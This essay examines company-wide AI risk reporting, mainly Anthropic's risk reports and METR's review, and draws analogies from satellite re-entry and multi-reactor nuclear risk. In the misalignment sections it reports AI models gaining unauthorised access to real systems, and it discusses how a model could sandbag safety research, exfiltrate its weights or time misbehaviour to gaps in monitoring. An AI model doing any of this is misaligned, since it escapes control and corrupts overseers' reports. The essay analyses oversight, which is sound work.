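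Rating each threat "low" or "very low" is consistent with a wide range of total risks. Suppose "very low" meant a probability of up to 0.1% a year and "low" meant up to 1%. If the threats were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 1.3%, and novel weapons would account for most of it. That breakdown would help readers judge where Anthropic should direct additional safety work. But adding the risks together would count some catastrophes twice, because Anthropic is concerned about sabotage mainly as something that makes the other catastrophes more likely.

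Anthropic also discussed marginal and industry-wide ("absolute") risk for each threat, but neither is the total risk from its own models. In an industry of five developers, each with an independent risk of 1% a year, the industry-wide risk would be about 4.9% a year.

Version 3.4 of the policy adds to the confusion by describing "absolute" risk as what is left after Anthropic's mitigations, which sounds more like the company's own residual risk. It does put some limits on the use of marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its marginal contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about how its competitors compare. When that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

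### METR's review

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the shortest of the arguments behind these ratings. METR, which received some non-public material for the review, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

METR's finding that the argument was inadequate doesn't mean that the risk was high. At the time, Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 far from able to automate all R&D work. But a company-wide report relies on a few broad judgements, so a weak argument for one of them affects the assessment of every model.

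The conclusion was also narrower than the report's scope might suggest. It covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to any more capable model in use inside the company. That limit is important because automated R&D would probably begin in internal research, even if the conclusion was reasonable for the models that Anthropic had analysed.

Anthropic soon needed a new analysis, and in April it published a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It rated the risk from the model's autonomous actions as very low, but higher than for previous models. Because the headline rating stayed in the same category, a reader who compared only the ratings would have missed the increase.

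### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report's misalignment chapter covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, the unreleased internal model that Axios reported on.

Model 2 shows why it can be hard to pick one "most capable" model. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, but less capable in some areas. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi compares two results. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates with about a month of progress. The gap was much larger on a test of finding the root causes of difficult problems that had come up in Anthropic's own work. Model 2 solved 62.8%, Mythos 5 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview 54.8%.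 Analysing two models was therefore reasonable, and a report on released models alone would have missed the highest score.

Anthropic defined misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, after mitigation, from misaligned computations in the covered models. Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic set for the model.

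On paper, this definition is a sum that covers both models and gives more weight to the one people use more, since more use means more computations. It doesn't include harm from older models. Anthropic used older models mainly as evidence, reasoning that since those with similar training had shown no severe, widespread misalignment, the new ones probably had none either.

Anthropic then divided the total into three parts:

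- harm from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of eight listed pathways;
- harm from misalignment that arises naturally but acts in some other way;
- harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system created on purpose.

The pathways include a model holding back effort on safety research, escaping with a copy of its own weights, and influencing decisions in major governments. In two others, a model could leave hidden weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or corrupt the later model's training data. Separate reports on each model could easily leave out these two pathways, so a company-wide report is a natural place to cover them.

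Most of the argument concerns the first part, which Anthropic called covered risk and broke down further:

covered risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so testers should have a good chance of seeing it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For the two unknown types, Anthropic considered only severe cases, meaning those that could contribute to one of the pathways. Each of the three terms is a product:

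probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's claims about these factors amount to the following:

| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
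| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, when combined with expected harm | Combined with probability | Low |

Many of these ratings depend on a single claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This means they probably can't reason or act against Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. The absence of such evidence is reassuring if the claim is true, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims also fail if it is false.

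### Why the factors depend on each other

A made-up example shows how much this shared assumption could matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the models lack strong covert capabilities. If they lack them, the probability of pervasive misalignment is 0.1%, and safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If they have them, the probability of pervasive misalignment is 5%, and safeguards would fail to prevent 90% of the harm.

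Averaged over both cases, the probability of pervasive misalignment is 0.59%, and safeguards would miss 18% of the harm. The risk has to be calculated separately for each case, because the misalignment would mostly occur in the case where the safeguards are weak. This gives 0.46%, more than four times the 0.11% from multiplying the averages. If pervasive misalignment occurred, safeguards would miss about 78% of the harm.

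Anthropic's claim that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment has the same problem. thezvi rejects it because such misalignment, if it existed, would already have escaped detection, so Anthropic would be unlikely to have dealt with it. That seems right. Anthropic's case here depends mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist.

Anthropic has a better argument for the other two types. A misaligned model would probably have to act badly many times to cause a catastrophe, so monitors would have many chances to catch it. If they had an independent 10% chance of noticing each attempt, they would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. The chance of detection grows with the number of attempts by the same formula that makes total risk grow with the number of systems.

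The chances of catching each attempt would not be independent if a model could predict where the monitoring was weak. Anthropic's automated monitoring covers much of its staff's use of the models for coding and similar work, but it often checks only a sample, and researchers manually review about 50 of the most concerning cases a week. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps. If a model made all 20 attempts in unmonitored work, the chance of catching it would be zero.

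thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice, since it found out that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of past runs. The break-ins took place in a third party's evaluation environment, so they don't directly test the monitoring of internal use. They do show that several serious incidents can go unnoticed for some time.

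### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents because it had become less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate of expected harm. Suppose a developer had been confident that the risk was 0.05% a year, and now thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 2%. The average rises to about 0.25%, five times the earlier figure, even though the developer still thinks 0.05% is most likely.

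The higher rating was probably unavoidable anyway. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. As thezvi points out, that rating alone means the risk from misalignment as a whole must be at least "low". Anthropic could reply that "very low" described only the covered risk, which excludes deliberate misalignment, but in that case it wasn't the right rating to compare with the total.

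Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" in February to "low", after finding that it had left some contractor traffic without classifiers for 11 months. For automated R&D, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as staying at "low", but with noticeably less confidence because the best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. February's table had "very low", so this appears to be an increase as well. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's internal research, although the company did not believe that it had doubled the pace.

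The revision for weapons is an argument for periodic reports. The models had not changed, so a per-release system might not have reconsidered them. The revision also shows that a company-wide rating can be wrong for months because of a gap in safeguards that nobody at the company has noticed.

### Can anyone use a total that nobody has calculated?

thezvi calls Anthropic's definition of risk an "accounting identity", meaning that it is true by definition. He accepts that one could in principle add up the expected harm from every computation, but he doesn't know how to do it or how to use the result. He makes a similar point about the three factors, which would be useful if someone could measure them.

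This is a fair criticism of the definition as a way to calculate risk, because nobody can inspect billions of computations and assign an expected harm to each. But an identity can still help to organise an argument. Critics can use it to decide where to direct an objection, as thezvi's own review does by going through the claims one by one. It can also expose inconsistencies without anyone needing a number, as it did with the rating for deliberate misalignment.

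The identity is less useful for harms outside the list of pathways. Anthropic claims that the list is sufficient for its purposes, partly because it tried to think of other pathways and found none that changed its assessment. thezvi disagrees, arguing that dealing with eight dangers a developer has thought of is weak evidence about the ones it hasn't. He also finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. As he understands it, Anthropic omits them because they are not catastrophic enough on their own. The assessment of the whole company covers all the relevant models, but only for the chosen threats.

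### The gap before publication

Anthropic used the full 30 days that its policy allows between the coverage date and publication. During that time it released Claude Opus 5, so the August report did not cover a model that customers could already use. On 30 July it also reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Then on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

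Anthropic gave these incidents as its reason for raising the misalignment rating. The policy allows a report to include information from after the coverage date but doesn't guarantee that this information is complete. Here it was incomplete because Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of the UK incident before publishing.

Some gap is hard to avoid in a 186-page report that several people have to check and approve. Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that it could be more thorough than in its system cards without having to add very recent changes at short notice. It also wants each report to stay applicable for several months. This is a reasonable compromise, but the delay adds to the time between reports. If Anthropic waits the full six months before publishing again, the information its current report is sure to cover will be about seven months old by then.

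Anthropic covered Opus 5 in a system card instead, comparing it with models it had already assessed. Under the policy's timetable, the next full report would be due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. To keep its judgement more up to date, a developer could publish a short supplement whenever it releases a model or learns of a serious incident, stating whether its company-wide ratings have changed. Anthropic's later system cards do part of this for misalignment.

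### Disagreeing in words

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low", while thezvi is inclined to call it "medium". They partly disagree about the evidence, since he doubts several of Anthropic's arguments. But he also knows of no strict definition of these ratings, so part of the difference may only be in word choice.

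## Putting a number and a limit on the developer's total

A numeric risk estimate would show how far apart "low" and "medium" are, and a limit would oblige the developer to act when its risk became too high. Supporters of a numeric total want the estimate and the limit to cover everything a developer runs, because the public bears the combined risk even when each model meets its own limit.

Suppose a regulator allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe. A developer with three models at the limit has a total of about 0.03% a year. If it expands to twelve such models, the total quadruples to about 0.12%, but the developer still complies with the limit. To hold the total at 0.03%, the regulator would have to tighten the limit to 1 in 40,000 per model, and again whenever the developer added another model, which would amount to limiting the total indirectly.

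Koessler and colleagues apply similar reasoning to types of harm. They argue that a threshold covering fewer risk scenarios should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. The same reasoning applies to a threshold that covers one model out of many.

The choice of unit also affects the developer's incentives. If each model has its own limit, the developer gains nothing by retiring an old model or making one much safer than its limit requires. If the limit applies to the total, either step leaves more of the limit for other models. The developer then has to decide whether an old model with few customers and weak filters is worth the share of the limit it uses. It also has a reason to do safety work wherever the same effort reduces risk most, even on models that already meet their individual limits.

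The argument for limiting total risk also applies to the industry as a whole, since the public bears the risk from every developer. The case for setting the limit at the developer is mainly practical. A developer's management controls all the systems in its total and can trade one off against another, whereas an industry limit would need a regulator to divide it among competitors.

### What the proposals set limits on

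In 2024, Koessler and colleagues made an early case for AI risk thresholds, which they tie to decisions such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. In one of their examples, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. This threshold would apply to the added risk from one decision about one system. They don't say whether twelve such decisions would share one allowance or each get their own.

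Whether a threshold for marginal risk limits the developer's total risk depends on the baseline, which is unsettled. If the baseline excludes the company's existing systems, twelve increases of 0.01 percentage points add up to 0.12, far above a limit of 0.01. If it includes them, each release's increase is counted separately, so the threshold limits only the risk added by a single release.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds for the industry. Each company would have to meet them separately, so they don't set a limit on the industry's combined risk. Their unit also varies with the threat.

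For cyberattacks, the rule applies to each model separately. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, even if only in some attempts. Testers would fix the computing budget in advance, because models get further with more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have crossed the threshold when they came out in April 2026. A developer with eight such models would have to protect each of them, but the rule sets no limit on their combined risk.

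Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm that a model like Mythos Preview could add. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They do this for ten types of attack, from phishing to the compromise of national infrastructure, and add up the harm that AI contributes to each. Then they adjust the result for who can use the model:

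| Access to the model | Added harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

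The ranges reflect only the uncertainty about how much damage cybercrime does worldwide without AI. The paper uses $1 billion a year as a reference point. The amount comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year.

The calculation sums across types of attack but not across a developer's models. One model for vetted customers comes to $0.32 billion, well below the reference amount. Four such models would come to $1.28 billion if each led to separate attacks. That probably overstates the total, because some criminals would use one model in place of another, but under a per-model threshold nobody has a reason to estimate the overstatement.

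The threshold for automated AI research is closer to a measure of the developer than of a single model. It would apply if a company's models improved at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months. Anthropic's score on a combined index of benchmarks rose by 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is about 43.6 points a year, or about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, which is below the threshold. This measure can capture the combined effect of every AI system a company uses in its research, but it measures speed, so a developer can't add it to a probability of catastrophe.

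For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues don't set a numeric threshold because they consider the evidence too thin.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) focuses on models rather than the products built on them. However, it includes harm from "simultaneous failures of frontier models" in its definition of intolerable risk, and it recommends testing how models interact. A developer that only compared each model with its own limit could miss the risks from simultaneous failures and from interactions between models.

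### How a developer-wide cap would work

A regulator, or the developer itself, would first set an allowance for the year. The developer would then estimate the share of it that each system uses. Here is an invented example, with a cap of 50 in 100,000 (0.05%) a year:

| Part of the portfolio | Share, per 100,000 per year |
|---|---|
| Newest public model | 15 |
| Older public model | 12 |
| Fine-tunes for particular customers | 5 |
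| Internal research model | 10 |
| Reserve for failures involving several systems | 5 |
| Total | 47 |

The developer wants to release a model with an estimated risk of 14 in 100,000 but has room for only 3. It could retire the older public model, which would free up 12. If some of that model's users switched to the new one and raised its risk to 15, the total would reach the limit of 50. The developer could also keep all its existing models in service and reduce their combined risk by 11 through better filters or tighter access. If it could do neither, it would have to withhold the new model.

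The total would also depend on when the developer retired the older model. If the developer kept it for three months after the release so that customers could switch, it would add about 3, taking the total for the next 12 months to about 53. A developer would have to plan for the overlap or ask for a temporary exception.

Retiring a model wouldn't always free up its whole share. If people had already downloaded the weights, withdrawing the model from the developer's service would do little to reduce the risk. Someone could also steal a retired model's stored weights, so part of the share should remain until the developer deletes the weights or secures them well enough.

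A cap also needs a rule for when a developer learns that its risk is higher than it thought. If a filter shared by all its models turned out not to work, each model's contribution to the total risk could rise suddenly and put the developer over the limit without any release. Shutting everything down at once might seriously harm customers who depended on the models. Koessler and colleagues describe a system from other industries that could help, with two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer between the limits could keep its services running while it repaired the filter, but might not be allowed to add a model.

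One allowance may not be enough for harms of very different sizes. In the Dutch nuclear rules that Koessler and colleagues cite, the permitted probability falls 100-fold when deaths rise tenfold. An AI regulator with the same aversion to large accidents would give developers a much smaller allowance for a catastrophe that killed a million people than for one that killed a thousand.

### Satellites that each meet the limit

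US regulators have already faced this problem with satellites. Operators often dispose of old satellites in low orbit by letting them fall into the atmosphere, and pieces that don't burn up can hit people. In 2001 the US government set a guideline that each re-entry should have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone on the ground. Twenty years later, companies were applying to operate constellations of thousands of satellites.

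The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite communications, kept assessing casualty risk per satellite. *Risks Associated w Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations* (2021), a technical report that the non-profit Aerospace Corporation prepared for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quotes an FCC rule from 2020. Applicants would have to show that the calculated casualty risk "for an individual spacecraft" was below 1 in 10,000.

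In 2019, the government's guidance for its own satellites began recommending that programmes also limit the cumulative risk from a constellation. But commercial applicants didn't have to tell the FCC or the FAA how many satellites would re-enter each year or what the combined hazard would be, so the Aerospace Corporation had to estimate the yearly number by dividing each constellation's size by its satellites' design life.

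SpaceX had filed plans for about 41,900 Starlink satellites with a design life of five years, which works out to roughly 8,400 re-entries a year. If each satellite had exactly the permitted risk, all of them would be within the limit, but the expected number of casualties would be 0.84 a year.

The FAA, which licenses US launches, gave Congress its own estimate in *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023). It assumed that 12 planned constellations would be fully operating by 2035. If debris from Starlink satellites survived re-entry, about 28,000 hazardous fragments a year would come through the atmosphere, and the expected number of people injured or killed on the ground would be 0.6 a year. The FAA put the chance of debris bringing down an aircraft at 0.0007 a year.

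Starlink accounted for more than 85% of the expected risk. Dividing 85% of the 0.6 casualties among 8,400 satellites gives each one a risk of about 0.6 in 10,000. By this rough estimate, the average Starlink satellite would meet the limit, but the constellations together would injure or kill someone about every two years. The FAA observed that the FCC's regulation of individual spacecraft "does not account for cumulative risk".

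SpaceX asked federal regulators to correct the FAA's report (Wattles, 2023, *SpaceX fires back at FAA report*). In its letter of 9 October, it called the claims about injuries and deaths "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate" (CNN, carried by KTVZ). It also wrote that it designs its satellites to burn up completely, "and they do so" (Geo News, 2023), and complained that the Aerospace Corporation had not taken SpaceX's own analysis into account.

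The FAA's report had already allowed for this possibility. It noted that SpaceX had reported zero surviving debris in its FCC filings and that, if this was correct, the constellations would add very little to the existing risk. It recommended finding out definitively whether any debris survives.

SpaceX disputed the risk from each satellite, not the idea of adding the risks up. But the dispute mattered because of the total. A satellite would meet the FCC's individual limit whether its risk was zero or 0.6 in 10,000, so the rule gave nobody much reason to settle the question. With thousands of re-entries a year, that small difference meant either almost no casualties or one every two years.

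Limiting the total would have been difficult even if everyone had agreed on the numbers. The FAA said it would need a new rule to consider cumulative risk when reviewing satellites for launch. It also said it would not make that rule if the FCC or the Department of Commerce began regulating the debris. The FAA had no authority over foreign companies' launches from outside the United States, so an operator could launch part of its constellation elsewhere and the FAA would review only the rest.

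The FAA calculated that a stack of 60 first-generation Starlink satellites weighed just over 17 tons, while the rocket stage that put them into orbit weighed more than 25. It concluded that a safety assessment of a constellation must also include the rocket stages. A developer could make a similar mistake by counting its public AI models but leaving out the internal systems used to build them.

A cap on re-entry risk alone could also shift danger from the ground to orbit. An operator close to its limit might leave dead satellites in orbit, where they could collide with working ones. Objects in orbit came within 5 kilometres of each other 210 times in one week in 2014, and about 60,000 times a week in August 2021. Retiring an AI model usually reduces the risk, whereas a satellite threatens people on the ground mainly when its operator disposes of it. But a cap that covers only public AI models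 would create a similar incentive, since a developer could meet it by moving its most dangerous work inside the company.

### Are the numbers good enough?

The satellite estimates varied widely even though satellites are physical objects on fairly predictable paths. A separate assessment, The Aerospace Corporation's *Large Constellation Disposal Hazards*, estimated up to one casualty every ten years and noted that there was little hard data on how much debris survives reentry.

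AI risk estimates are worse. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Anterola and colleagues show that two reasonable methods can give very different results. In simulated attacks on a corporate network, Mythos Preview succeeded about 60% of the time, but multiplying the estimated chances of success for each stage of such an attack gave 8.4%.

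This is a serious objection to any numeric limit, including a per-model limit. Adding the estimates together doesn't necessarily increase their proportional error. If a developer underestimates every model's risk by half because it trusts a shared filter too much, its total is also half the true figure. The main difference is that the developer can no longer treat each error as too small to matter.

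Even a poor estimate can show whether a risk exceeds the limit when the risk is far from it. In the cyberattack table, the estimated harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview exceeds the $1 billion reference amount even at the bottom of the range. That conclusion also holds after correcting for AI's help to defenders, which the table leaves out. If better defences offset 75% of the harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, the central estimate would fall from $67.9 billion to about $30.7 billion.

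Totals close to the limit are the hard cases. Four models for vetted customers would add between $0.24 billion and about $2.5 billion, which could be well under the reference amount or well over it. These figures also depend heavily on guesses about how well the vetting works. A regulator could require the upper end of the range to be below the cap, which would give developers a reason to collect better evidence. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety for uncertain estimates.

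Crossing a limit doesn't have to lead to an automatic ban either. Koessler and colleagues suggest it could require the company to run further tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the decision. They recommend that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions rather than settle them. They prefer to use risk thresholds to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. A developer that expected to run twelve models could set those triggers by allotting each model a twelfth of its total risk allowance.

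Developers' incentive to produce low estimates is a harder problem. A cap of 0.05% allows five models at 0.01% each. If the developer lowers each estimate to 0.008%, it can add a sixth. Each change looks small, and an outsider would struggle to prove any of them wrong.

To make it harder for any one person to steer the result, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different parts of the estimate to separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much AI helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. They also accept that regulators may have to produce their own estimates, which would take considerable expertise.

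The present evidence is not strong enough to support a strict cap on the total risk from a developer's activities, especially for biological weapons. But a developer can already publish a range for its total risk, explain how it estimated that range, and let regulators use it as a reason to investigate. That would be more informative than publishing nothing about the total until the estimates are precise.

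### Large developers and split companies

A uniform cap would give a company with 500 million users the same risk allowance as one with 5 million. The larger company might have to turn customers away even if its models were safer. If those customers went to a competitor with weaker safeguards, the overall risk could rise.

A company could also gain a second allowance by splitting in two. The obvious remedy is to count all companies under common ownership or control as one developer. Contracts would be harder to deal with, because a developer might license a model to an independent company and argue that the risk now belonged to the licensee. A rule could keep the risk in the original developer's total for as long as anyone was using the model's weights. Perhaps the licensee could count it too, as long as nobody added the two companies' totals together.

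Limits per model are even more open to splitting, since dividing a product is much easier than dividing a company.

The complaint about size is stronger. A regulator could respond by giving larger allowances to companies that provide larger benefits. Koessler and colleagues report that shipping regulators have used a ratio of acceptable risk to benefit, taken from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. They doubt that this would work well for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. An allowance that rose with revenue would also let the total grow with the market, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

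Another possibility is to limit the industry's total risk and let developers trade shares of that limit, as some governments do with pollution permits. The safest developers could then serve more people without raising the combined limit. But a company could underestimate its risk and sell the allowance this freed up, so trading would require much more trustworthy estimates than anyone has now.

### Which model is responsible?

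A single figure of 0.05% doesn't show whether the risk comes from one dangerous model or is spread over twenty. It could also hide an increase in actual risk. A developer might release a model with a risk of 0.03% and stay within its limit by retiring several harmless older ones whose risks it had overestimated.

Developers should publish each model's share of the risk along with the total. A developer that caps its total risk would need the shares anyway to decide what to change. The satellite estimate was useful partly because the FAA attributed more than 85% of the risk to Starlink, which showed where better evidence on debris would matter most. With AI, some of the risk may come from several models acting together, and reporting that part separately would be more honest than dividing it arbitrarily among them.

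A developer could also keep a limit for each model as well as the cap on its total. In the example with a cap of 50 in 100,000, no model might be allowed more than 20 in 100,000. That would prevent one very dangerous model from taking up most of the total, while the cap would still prevent the developer from adding moderately dangerous models indefinitely.

### Risk per use

Some people would prefer to divide the risk by use, as aviation does in its limits per flight-hour. A service that answers ten times as many questions may do ten times as much good, but a total makes it look worse than a smaller service with the same risk per question. A figure per use also makes it easier to see whether the technology itself is getting safer.

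But the risk per use can fall while the danger to the public rises. If a developer halves the risk per conversation and the number of conversations grows tenfold, its total risk is five times as high. For a related reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Who bears the risk also matters. An airline passenger can weigh the risk of a flight against its benefit. Someone on the ground may never have used Starlink, and the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, so a low risk per customer is little comfort to either of them.

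A developer could meet a limit on risk per use without reducing its total risk. If it built its model into a spelling checker and added a billion harmless requests, the average risk would fall, but all the dangerous requests would remain. Other risks hardly depend on how much a model is used. A thief needs to steal a model's weights only once, and a few researchers using an internal model might create more danger than millions of customers making harmless requests.

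The amount of use is still worth reporting alongside the total. If a developer's risk doubled over a year, readers would want to know whether the number of customers or the risk per customer had doubled, because the remedies would differ.

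## What nuclear sites with several reactors showed

Nuclear regulators had to choose between estimating risk for each reactor and for a whole site long before AI developers faced a similar choice, and most chose to estimate it for each reactor. A power station with six reactors might have six estimates of the chance of a serious accident, and hardly anyone combined them into one for the site. In 2011, an accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a station with six reactors, damaged three of them within days. Engineers have since developed methods for assessing whole sites and tried them on real ones.

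### How risk came to be stated per reactor

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents happen and how bad they are by modelling the sequences of failures that lead to them. The US National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reduces it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts start with a trigger, such as a loss of grid power, and work out what would happen if particular pumps, valves or operators then failed.

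A Level 1 assessment follows accidents only as far as damage to the reactor's fuel. Its main result is the core damage frequency, usually given per reactor-year. Level 2 also estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 adds estimates of deaths, injuries and costs. Most operators do Level 1 and some of Level 2.

Counting risk per reactor was reasonable if the reactors at a site were nearly independent, and US design rules limited how much they could depend on each other. Reactors may share safety equipment only if sharing doesn't significantly impair the equipment's ability to do its job, and the operator must still be able to shut down the other reactors after an accident in one. When US regulators set the size of the restricted area around a site, they assumed that all interconnected reactors would release radioactive material at once, but they didn't consider how likely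 that was. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) large 1990 study of five US plants left out accidents at more than one reactor.

The main early exception was a Level 3 study for the planned two-reactor station at Seabrook, in New Hampshire. The study almost certainly dates from 1983, so it can't have been a response to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) dates it to December 1983, and *Holistic Approach to Multi-Unit Site Risk Assessment* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2017) also gives 1983, but *Multi-unit Level 2 probabilistic safety assessment* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2018) places it after Chernobyl.

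To settle questions about emergency planning, the Seabrook analysts looked for triggers that could affect both reactors, including earthquakes, flooding of the cooling-water pumps and a truck crashing into the transmission lines. They also allowed for the same fault disabling backup diesel generators at both. According to Kim and colleagues, accidents involving both reactors made up more than 14% of each reactor's core damage frequency, although the designers had made the two highly independent. The analysts also found that an accident at both could do much more than twice the harm of an accident at one.

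The owner never built the second reactor, and the method wasn't widely adopted. But 28 years before Fukushima, the study had shown that analysts could estimate the risk of a double accident and that this risk was too large to ignore.

### What happened at Fukushima Daiichi

Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had estimated a core damage frequency of about 1 in a million per reactor-year at full power. At that rate, a site with six reactors would have one damaged core about every 170,000 years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the station off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup power supplies. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

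TEPCO's estimates had two important gaps. According to the National Academies, Japanese operators' assessments covered only events inside the plant, so they left out earthquakes and tsunamis. TEPCO had also analysed a complete loss of AC power one reactor at a time, assuming that a neighbouring reactor could supply electricity. Units 1, 2 and 3 couldn't get that help because their neighbours had lost AC power too.

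The assumption had some basis, since Unit 5 did get power from a diesel generator that was still working at Unit 6. Shared equipment makes a site safer when only one reactor is in trouble, which is the case a per-reactor assessment usually examines.

Trouble at one reactor also made it harder to save the others. Higo and Miura (2026), in *Sequential Uncertainty Modeling for Unfolding Phenomena (SUM-UP) method*, describe several ways this happened:

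- The reactors competed for shared equipment.
- Hydrogen explosions and high radiation interrupted outdoor work.
- Debris from an explosion damaged portable equipment.

Staff were also in short supply because a crew restoring cooling at one reactor couldn't work at another at the same time. The OECD NEA's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021) similarly concludes that overlapping accidents can strain equipment and emergency resources that would have been enough for one accident at a time.

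Fukushima is weaker evidence against per-reactor figures than it may seem. If TEPCO had included large tsunamis in its assessment of each reactor, all six estimates would have been higher, and the company might have built better defences without calculating a total for the site. But the missing hazards and the missing total are related, because the hazards TEPCO left out were the ones most likely to strike every reactor at once, when help from a neighbouring reactor is least likely to be available.

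### Counting damage at a site

A site with several reactors needs more than one core damage frequency. Tyrväinen, Björkman and colleagues, in *A methodology for preliminary probabilistic multi-unit risk assessment*, define three, each per calendar year for the site:

- the single-unit frequency, for accidents that damage exactly one core;
- the multi-unit frequency, for accidents that damage two or more cores concurrently;
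- the site frequency, for accidents that damage at least one core, which is the sum of the other two.

Cooper and Kuritzky use "single-unit" for the traditional figure for one reactor, even though that figure includes accidents that also damage a neighbouring reactor.

Suppose a site has two identical reactors, each with a core damage frequency of f per year, and a fraction s of the accidents at each reactor also damage the other. Then:

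both damaged = s × f

exactly one damaged = 2 × (1 − s) × f

at least one damaged = (2 − s) × f

If two reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in a given year and are independent, the chance that both suffer it in the same year is 1 in 10,000 squared, or 1 in 100 million. If 10% of the accidents at each reactor involve both, that chance is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher.

| Per year | Independent | 10% of accidents involve both |
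|---|---|---|
| Exactly one core damaged | 2.0 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Both cores damaged | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one core damaged | 2.0 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| Expected number of damaged cores | 2.0 in 10,000 | 2.0 in 10,000 |

The figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor therefore understates the site's danger in two ways. With two reactors, the frequency of at least one accident is about twice that figure. The figure also doesn't show how often both reactors will fail together, and an estimate that assumes independence will be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Multiplying by the number of reactors corrects only the first error.

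The shared accidents reduce the chance of at least one accident from 2.0 to 1.9 in 10,000, because some accidents now coincide, but the expected number of damaged cores stays the same. If harm were proportional to the number of damaged cores, expected harm wouldn't change either, and shared accidents would matter only to people who particularly wanted to avoid the largest disasters.

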